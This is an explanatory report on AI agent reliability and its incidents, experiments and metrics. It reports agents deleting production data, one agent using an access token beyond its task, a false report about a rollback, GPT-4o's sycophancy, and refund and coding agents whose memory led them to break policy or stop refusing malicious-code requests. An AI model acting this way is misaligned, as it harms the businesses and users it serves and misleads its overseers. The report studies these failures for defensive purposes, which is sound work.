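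| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

Repeating a rule had little effect, which fits Lemkin's experience with his eleven warnings. A rule such as "change nothing without permission" doesn't help an agent that fails to recognise a test run as a dangerous change. In the Replit rebuild, a note that the tests drop the production database was more useful. But only someone who knew about the hazard could write that note, and a business that knew its tests erased live records would presumably fix the tests.

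Missing information doesn't explain every failure. The researchers also stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the model choose that step again under different conditions. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm, wherever the warning appeared. In another 42, the model kept taking the harmful step even when a warning came directly before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of those 42.

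Asking the user for confirmation worked best in testing, with no harm in any of 135 sessions across the five models. Tracking where data came from also prevented all harm in the basic tests. But the confirmation result depends on an ideal user, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. A real user might well approve a request to run the tests without knowing that this would erase the database. Confirmation can also keep models from finishing their tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks when confirmation was required, although the other four models finished between 17 and 22.

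### How much weight the rates can bear

Three runs per condition are too few to show much about any single model. A model that causes harm 30 per cent of the time would cause none in three sessions about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Even the clearest possible result, harm in all three incident sessions and in none of three control sessions, would arise by chance one time in 20. Pooling the five models gives 15 incident sessions, enough to detect large effects. On that basis the researchers rated 32 replications as supported and 23 as suggestive. Two more caused harm but had no control, and the remaining 51 caused no harm.

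The researchers' headline figure, that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of replications, includes results from outside the main runs. In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 per cent. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23 without any change to the rebuild, including one in which an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. A further 16 caused harm in later rounds, usually after the researchers had restored a missing product detail or given the agent more time. The researchers did not reproduce the harm in the remaining 12.

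AI agents also built the replications and could have made mistakes, so a different model rebuilt 11 incidents as a check, without seeing the first versions. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in one set and 11 of 33 in the other, but the two sets agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents. The rates for groups of incidents are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident. In seven replications, the control also differed from the incident condition in more than the hazard, so other differences may have caused part of the measured effect.

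Most sessions ran in the researchers' simulated setting. When they reran ten of the rebuilt incidents in Codex CLI and Claude Code, each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All the harmful sessions came from one incident, in which the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored in Apple's iCloud and then deleted the originals. The same models did about as much harm in the simulated setting, which suggests that the setting did not inflate the rates, at least for this kind of task.

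### PocketOS and the AWS outage

On 24 April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

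To do that it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete data. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

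Crane blamed Cursor for breaking its own safety rules, and Railway for tokens that could do anything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that its interface had always carried out whatever an authenticated program requested. The agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job is an automated script that tests or releases software). Railway nevertheless changed the interface so that customers can reverse any deletion for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. It also recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

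The cause of a 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is more disputed. Press reports attributed it to Kiro, an AI coding tool that had supposedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon denied that Kiro was responsible and blamed misconfigured access controls. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a cloud-operations task, no model they tried repeated the deletion. This doesn't rule out Kiro as the cause, because the public reports leave out most of what happened before the command, and the researchers had to guess those details.

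The two explanations could both be true. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and bad access controls may have let it.

### Do agents only inherit risk?

Amazon's explanation is one version of a wider argument, stated in the title of Cosgrove's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (2026). In its strongest form, the argument is that an agent can do only what its permissions allow, and any other program with the same permissions could do the same damage. Replit's shared database and Railway's unrestricted tokens were dangerous before any agent used them. A careless employee or a faulty script could have deleted the same data, and Knight Capital's losses came from a static program.

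The remedies also support this argument. Replit separated its databases and Railway delayed its deletions, and neither change required a better AI model. Both would have protected customers against ordinary scripts too. The ROGUE-AI experiments seem to settle the matter, because harm almost vanished in the controls and differences between models explained only 2 per cent of the variation. If the argument is right, a business should spend its money on repairing permissions and needn't treat agents as a special kind of risk.

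It is good advice on where to start, but the experiments don't prove the argument. Suppose harm occurs only when a hazard is present and a program takes the action that sets it off. Then

Pr[harm] = Pr[hazard] × Pr[action | hazard]

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the program does. The controls therefore should show almost no harm, as they did, whether or not agents add risk. Agents could add risk only through the second factor, and to measure that, an experimenter would have to keep the hazard in place and replace the agent with a static tool.

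Wang and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but their two test scripts come close to it. Both had the same access as the agent. The reckless script did the damage and the careful one didn't, because only the first contained the harmful command. For a static tool, the second factor is therefore close to either zero or one, and the owner can find out which by reading or testing the tool. For the agents in the study, it was somewhere in between and changed with the model and the wording of the task.

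In the Replit rebuild, a static tool could easily have done the same damage. A script that ran the tests every night would have wiped the records on its first night, even with the freeze in place, unless someone had switched it off. But in the original incident, by SaaStr's account, the agent responded to empty query results by running destructive commands that nobody had asked for. A static tool would have done that only if a programmer had explicitly programmed that response.

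PocketOS is the clearest case against the argument. The token could already delete everything, but a script for managing web addresses would have used it only for that. Abdelwahab is right that Railway would have responded the same way to a CI job that sent the same request, but no one had written a job that searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete a volume. Calling this permission "inherited" is also misleading, because Crane never gave the agent the token for that task.

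A defender of the argument could fairly reply that people improvise too. An employee in a hurry might also borrow a password from a shared folder, and businesses have long used narrow permissions to contain such shortcuts. An employee is therefore a better model than a script for deciding what an agent may access. But by the same reasoning, replacing a script with an agent raises the risk, even if replacing an employee with an agent may not.

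An agent may be safer than a script for a task whose usual steps are already dangerous. A script that contains a harmful command will run it despite a warning, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always stopped when a note explained the consequence. In the Replit rebuild, Codex CLI and Claude Code asked for permission, but a nightly test script would have erased the data without asking.

Bad permissions also don't explain the agent's false report about the rollback. Static software can produce false records too, as Horizon did, but an ordinary deletion script doesn't give advice on recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started to rebuild his records by hand, the false report would have added to the harm from the deletion. Separate databases would have protected the live data, but they wouldn't have corrected the agent's advice.

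A business has to inspect more with an agent than with a static tool. For the tool, it only has to check what the program's own commands touch. A forgotten token with too many permissions is a flaw, but it may sit in a file for years without doing harm if no program looks for it. An agent may look for it the first time a task goes wrong, so the business has to check everything the agent can reach, including files unrelated to the agent's task.

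## Testing an agent, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A business can test an agent carefully and still not know how often it will fail, because it may handle the same request differently the next time. The vendor may also change the model after the test. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas, although the new version had done well in most of OpenAI's checks.

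### Why one passed test settles less

A deterministic program returns the same output for the same input in the same state, so a tester needs to run each case only once. If the shop's rule-based program correctly refuses a refund on day 31, running that case again would add no information.

Testing an agent requires several runs of each case, because the same input can produce different results. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice. The agent then acts on what the model wrote, so a small early difference can lead it to use different tools and reach a different result.

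Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs. They combined three models with two scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Each of the six resulting agents attempted 500 programming tasks ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the agent and temperature, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. If a vendor reports a 3-point improvement from a single run, the improvement may therefore be due to chance.

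Those percentages are averages over 500 tasks, so they hide much of the variation between attempts at the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues show this variation with two measures: pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* succeed.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
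| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The stronger agent was also more consistent, but it succeeded on every attempt at only about half of the tasks. Both models are much less capable than the best current ones, so the exact figures may not apply to a product on sale today.

Agents' scores on office tasks also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A buyer who saw only the better run would have greatly overestimated the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that about 54 per cent of the variation in its agents' scores was noise between identical runs rather than an effect of the agents' configuration.

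### Four parts of reliability

Success rates alone don't show whether an agent is fit for a job. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and divided agent reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it means | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions | Five runs of each task, comparing results, steps and costs |
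| Robustness | Performance holds up when conditions change slightly | Reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence matches its actual performance | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | The agent seldom breaks rules, and any violations do little harm | A language model checked the records for violations and graded them |

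Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. But if it states 80 per cent for every task, a manager can't use the figure to decide which results to check. The agent also needs discrimination, which means stating higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

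For consistency of results, the researchers use the formula

*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (2*p*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's success rate on task *t*. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at ¼, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

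At *p* = 0.9 the score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. That is reasonable for an agent that is right nine times out of ten, because its probability of handling eight such requests in a row is only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The score is also 0.64 at *p* = 0.1, since consistency measures steadiness and not quality. Using five runs per task makes agents look steadier than they are. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but would score 0.2 on average.

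Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency. Suppose one always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on each task. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A business could give the first agent only the 60 tasks it can do, but selecting tasks this way would not make the second more reliable.

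Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds, changes or cancellations. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

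Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability improved much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool faults, but many were sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

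Recent models were, however, better calibrated and broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was still a wrong charge or refund, which is an expensive mistake for a shop.

A rule-based refund program would score 1 for outcome consistency, even if one of its rules were wrong. But it might score lower than an agent on robustness, because a renamed data field could stop it completely. An agent may therefore be more reliable than a static tool in some respects, and a business has to decide which dimension matters most for the task.

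The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and that its safety results depend on a language model's judgement. They also answer the objection that better models will make separate reliability tests unnecessary. An agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. How much reliability is enough depends on who checks the work. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision.

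### How many runs a buyer needs

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. If errors are independent and the agent doesn't correct them, raising the success rate per step from 98 to 99 per cent increases the success rate of a 20-step task from 67 to about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰), so almost one task in five still fails.

When one agent checks another, it is risky to assume that their mistakes are independent. If each misses one bad refund in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the checker may catch nothing the first agent missed, and one bad refund in ten still gets through. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that their failures are independent.

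Rare failures take many runs to rule out. If an agent fails with probability *q* on each run, the probability of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. For *q* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. A buyer who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 30 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

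Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, a shop that handles 2,000 refund requests a day would have two failures daily, or $2,000 in losses if each costs $1,000. The limit applies only if the test requests resemble the real ones, because 3,000 runs of one easy request show almost nothing about how the agent will handle a difficult one.

The same limit applies to testing a static tool on a random sample of requests, although the tool's owner can often read its rules too.

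### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the following year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company makes these updates. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good responses. The model then generates its own responses, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

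The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

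The SEC could trace Knight's failure to a particular counter, flag and server, whereas OpenAI could say only that each change may have contributed.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem:

- Its standard evaluations, which cover such things as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the evaluations that decided whether to launch a model measured sycophancy.
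- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on users' approval, which the training had just taught the model to seek. A model could therefore do better in the test by flattering users more.

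The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By the weekend, people were complaining about excessive and inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

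Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI had not announced the update before releasing it because it expected only a subtle change. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for sycophancy, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch.

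### What carries over to agents

GPT-4o in ChatGPT gave advice, and a person decided whether to follow it. A business agent may act on the same kind of judgement without asking anyone. A refund agent might start to accept weak claims if an update made its model more sycophantic. A frozen classifier with the same permission to pay refunds would keep approving the same requests. OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of agents, so this is an inference from how agents use models. An agent that matches invoices and never talks to customers may be much less affected.

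A business might also take longer to notice a bad update. ChatGPT's users complained within days because the flattery annoyed them, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. Suppose an update raises the share of requests that the shop wrongly pays from 1 to 3 per cent. With 2,000 requests a day and $50 lost per error, the extra loss is $2,000 a day, or $10,000 over five days and $60,000 over a month. Restoring the old model would stop the extra errors but wouldn't recover the money already paid out.

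Businesses don't always control when their model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that vendors may update a hosted model, its safety policies or its servers without changing the address customers send requests to. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version, but according to *AI Assurance* (2026), vendors retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so these customers eventually have to update too.

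### Claude Code in March and April 2026

An agent can also change while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
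| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted reasoning at every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words | Coding quality fell, by 3 per cent on one evaluation |

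The faulty deletion was an ordinary software bug that a static program could also have. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle. Its effect was less ordinary because the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps.

Claude Code's new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, which made its programming worse. In a static tool such as a payroll program, a limit on message length would not change anyone's salary. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It measured the 3 per cent drop only after the complaints, when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

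Anthropic also found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Testing is difficult for a similar reason, because an agent's results vary from run to run. If an update reduced an agent's success rate from 90 to 87 per cent, a tester would need about 1,800 separate runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A business that runs 50 test cases after each update would probably miss it.

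### Test evidence belongs to a version

Each of these changes made earlier test results a poorer guide to the agent's behaviour. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use. They recommend recording any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it may affect. The "version" a business tests is therefore the whole system, and a model's name identifies only one part of it.

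A new version needs retesting even if its average score is better. Suppose an old version gets 90 of 100 cases right and its replacement gets 93. The new version may have fixed eight cases and broken five, and one of the five may be the case the business depends on most. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each broken case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct cases that the new version gets wrong, here 5 out of 90, or 5.6 per cent.

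Such losses can be large. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how relevant documents are to a search. Qwen 3.0 got 22.6 per cent of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had made correctly wrong. The loss also depended on the prompt. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, it was 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. These models made single judgements and weren't agents, but an agent makes many such judgements during a task.

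For decisions with a few possible outcomes, such as paying, refusing or passing a request to a person, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

This is the probability that the two versions produce different outcomes for the same request *x*. It also roughly indicates how far the old test results still apply. If the new version fails on a request, either the old version failed too or the outcome changed, so the new failure rate is at most the old rate plus *D*. If 3,000 runs without a failure limited the old rate to 0.1 per cent, and 1 per cent of outcomes have changed, the new limit is 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high. The true rate may be much lower than this limit, or even lower than the old rate, but the old tests can't show that.

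This works only if the outcomes are recorded in enough detail. If two versions both choose "pay", but one pays the wrong amount, a test that records only "pay" will miss the difference. Random variation also raises *D*. An agent that pays a request in 90 per cent of runs will produce different outcomes in 18 per cent of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even without an update. A tester should therefore first measure how often runs of the old version differ from each other, and count only disagreement above that level as a sign of drift.

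### The case for updating

Updates also remove faults, so a business that refuses them keeps those faults. When Wang and colleagues tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on their rebuilt incidents, it avoided harm in five that at least four earlier models had repeated, including the deletion of the iCloud files. Returning to an older model can also introduce errors. In the study of relevance judgements, changing from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the correct judgements, but the reverse change lost 21.8 per cent.

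An update can improve a model in one way and make it worse in another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reported that in OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six measures, though fewer than the model from August. Whether this is an improvement depends on what a business uses the model for. A shop, for example, might accept a little more flattery in return for correct information about its refund policy.

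The sensible response is to test each update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatically blocking a new version until it meets the business's own safety and performance standards. Repeating existing tests can be cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running all their replications on one more model at $0.54 to $47, depending on the model. Writing good tests and examining the failures takes much more work.

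A gate can't stop a change that the vendor makes without notice. In that case the business can only repeat its tests at regular intervals, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, and accept that it may find a fault some time after it has begun to cost money. An agent with memory needs the same regular tests.

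## Customer-service agents that learn from past feedback

An agent with memory can change its behaviour without a model update. CNBC reported an apparent example in early 2026. A customer-service agent had started approving refunds that company policy didn't allow, supposedly because customers who received them left good reviews.

The evidence for this story is thin. *Silent Failure at Scale*, a blog post by the software vendor Beam AI, dates the CNBC report to 1 March 2026. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, traces the refund story to Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity. It says the agent ignored the refund policy but doesn't mention reviews. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news site, reports that IBM discovered the agent and that it was optimising for reviews instead of following policy.

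Neither account names the business or gives a date or an amount, and it's unclear whether IBM built the agent, ran it or investigated it for someone else. Neither cites records showing why the agent approved the refunds. Customers may simply have persuaded it to approve them, or the policy may have been ambiguous. The story illustrates a possible failure, but the evidence that agents can fail this way comes from experiments.

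### How a good rating can become a bad rule

These agents save a record of each case, including the request, the action taken and the customer's rating. When a new request arrives, the software finds similar records and adds them to the model's prompt, sometimes with a success rate for each action. The model then tends to choose actions that were rated well before, even though its weights haven't changed.

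Suppose the shop's agent counts any rating of 90 or more out of 100 as a success. It has explained the refund policy to 20 customers with late claims, and 12 of them gave it such a rating, a success rate of 60 per cent. It then refunds a blender 45 days after delivery, although the limit is 30 days, and the customer gives it 100. Its memory now records a success rate of 100 per cent for refunds, based on one case. If the agent refunds the next late claim too, it will probably get another good rating, which will add a second success to the record for refunds.

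Part of the problem is that one case is weak evidence, and more cases would correct a fluke. But customers do prefer refunds, so more cases would also confirm that refunds earn better ratings. The agent's lesson would then be accurate, but following it would lose the shop money. If each rating point is worth 50 cents in future sales, a refund rated 100 brings in $50 and costs $120, while a refusal rated 60 brings in $30 and costs nothing. An agent that sees only the ratings will still prefer the refund.

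The shop's rule-based program would keep refusing late claims whatever customers thought of it. If developers trained a frozen classifier on customers' ratings instead of staff decisions, it could have the same bias as the agent. But it would overpay from the first day, so they could catch the problem by testing it before launch.

An employee whose bonus depends on ratings might also become too generous, so this is partly an incentive problem that businesses already know from managing people. But an employee's bad habit usually spreads slowly, while agents that share a memory can all start using the same bad record at once.

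### An agent as four changeable parts

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments on this problem. The paper uses "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and possibly harmful results, even without an attacker.

They describe an agent by four parts that can change:

*θ* = (*M*, *mem*, *T*, *W*)

*M* is the language model, *mem* the memory, *T* the set of tools and *W* the workflow, meaning the order in which the agent carries out its steps. After each task *i*, the agent has a record of its steps, *τ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and some feedback, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, which may come from a customer or from the agent's own assessment. An update rule *f* then produces the agent that will handle the next task:

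*θ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *f*(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *τ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)

For a static tool, *f* would always return *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> unchanged. The refund agent would change only *mem*, while other agents retrain their model, write new tools or rearrange their workflow.

Developers choose the update rule to maximize total utility, Σ *u*(*τ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>), which usually measures task performance. A shortcut that raises measured performance counts as an improvement even when it breaks a policy. Developers could include the cost of a refund in *u*, but they would first have to know which refunds were wrong.

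### Forty cases with misleading records

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance to test how memory affects decisions. Each case gave the model a new request and six past experiences, three successful and three unsuccessful. The experiences made an action look good even though it was wrong for the new request.

In the service cases, the prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed each action's past success rate. In one example, the customer asks only about the exchange policy. The sensible response is to explain it, but an agent that relies on its records might offer a refund the customer never requested.

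The researchers ran seven models on the cases three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human then judged the responses. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made harmful choices in more than 60 per cent of cases. The average was 71.8 per cent, or about 29 of the 40 cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a user with a gunshot wound only by reassuring them and suggesting deep breathing.

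Without memory, none of the models made a harmful choice. Like the matched controls in the rebuilt agent incidents, this baseline suggests that the records caused the harm and that the models could otherwise handle the requests.

The baseline rate may be artificially low, though. The AI judge had to decide whether the agent's memory had led it to make an inappropriate decision. If the researchers used the same question for the runs without memory, the judge could hardly have answered yes. The human judge offers some protection against this. A rate near zero is also plausible, since an agent with no record of popular refunds has little reason to offer one to someone asking about exchanges.

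### A simulation of 100 customer requests

The records in the 40 cases were written by hand, so they can't show whether an agent would collect misleading records on its own. To test this, Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model.

In each round, a simulated customer described a problem or asked about a policy. The service agent received the request along with its own past experience, then chose an action such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund. An evaluator playing the customer rated the response, and the software added the rating to the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries.

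The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings, and as its memory grew, it came to prefer refunds whatever the customer had asked.

A test of ten queries can miss smaller changes. An agent that made harmful choices on 5 per cent of requests would pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so the decline may have begun before round 60. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of simulation is less suitable for showing statistical significance. Another run might go wrong in round 20 or not at all.

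It's also unclear how the researchers instructed the evaluator to rate the agent in the refund scenario. The instructions printed with the simulation are for a sales scenario, in which the customer gives a high score only if the representative lies about the product. If the refund instructions were similar, the researchers built a conflict between the ratings and the company's interests into the simulation. It would then show what an agent learns from bad feedback, but not how often real customers give it.

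### The coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests

Memory can weaken an agent's safeguards even when the stored tasks are harmless. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past work, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. They had it work through 50 ordinary programming problems in three rounds, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, such as spyware and ransomware, with and without its memory.

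| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a caution about using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests before it had any memory and 87 afterwards. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases with memory, the agent didn't refuse but the attack still failed, which can happen when an agent writes incomplete or irrelevant code.

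Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without checking whether it applies. In every stored task, the agent had tried to do what the user asked, so the memory may have made it more likely to do so again. They also suggest that safety training is often so shallow that later changes can erode it.

The longer prompt may explain part of the fall in refusals. Without memory, the agent received one sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant, while with memory it also received a long text about successful tasks and an instruction that it could learn from them. A long prompt of unrelated programming advice might also have reduced refusals, and the two refusal rates alone are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the memories. The practical result for a business would be similar, since an agent with memory normally has a longer prompt.

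The result suggests a similar risk in customer service, though the experiment didn't test it there. An agent whose memory consists mostly of cases with satisfied customers might become less likely to refuse a dishonest one. Past cases could not change a static refund program in this way.

### Retraining, new tools and new workflows

The other parts of an agent can also change for the worse, although the experiments on them are further from customer service.

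| Part that changed | What the experiments found | Result of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety declined in every model that trained on data it had generated | One model's safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level |
| Tools the agent wrote | An average of 65.5% of cases were unsafe across eight models | Not tested |
| Tools from the internet | Six models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of projects with hidden malicious code | Refusals rose to about 69% in two models |
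| Workflow | Refusals of malicious-code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Refusals rose to 13.1% |

In the retraining experiment, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, while the change in the refund simulation was sudden. A business might notice a gradual decline by comparing successive tests, but an agent with memory can change between tests after a single misleading experience.

In one example that could easily arise in a service department, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details such as names and telephone numbers from customer data. It later used the same program on medical data, and the program left in ages and postal codes, which can help to identify patients. The program had not changed, but the new task needed more protection. A static tool would have the same fault if an employee reused it carelessly, but an agent can reuse the program without any employee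 deciding to do so.

The changed workflow also looked harmless. It generated three answers and chose among them, a common way to improve programming results. But this step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful when the request was for malicious code.

The experiment with tools from the internet is weaker evidence about adaptation, because the models missed malicious code in projects they were seeing for the first time. This shows a risk of letting an agent add tools to itself, but not that the agent's behaviour got worse with experience.

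### How far the remedies helped

To reduce the risks from memory, Shao and colleagues tried adding a short note to the prompt that described the memories as "for reference only" and instructed the agent to decide independently based on the current situation. This reduced harmful choices in the 40 cases from an average of 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The coding agent's refusal rate, which had fallen by 45 percentage points, recovered by 12.5 points.

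Adding the caution is easy and worthwhile, but an agent that still makes the wrong choice in half of such cases needs stronger protection. These results are not surprising, since repeating a rule to the agent also had little effect in the rebuilt incidents.

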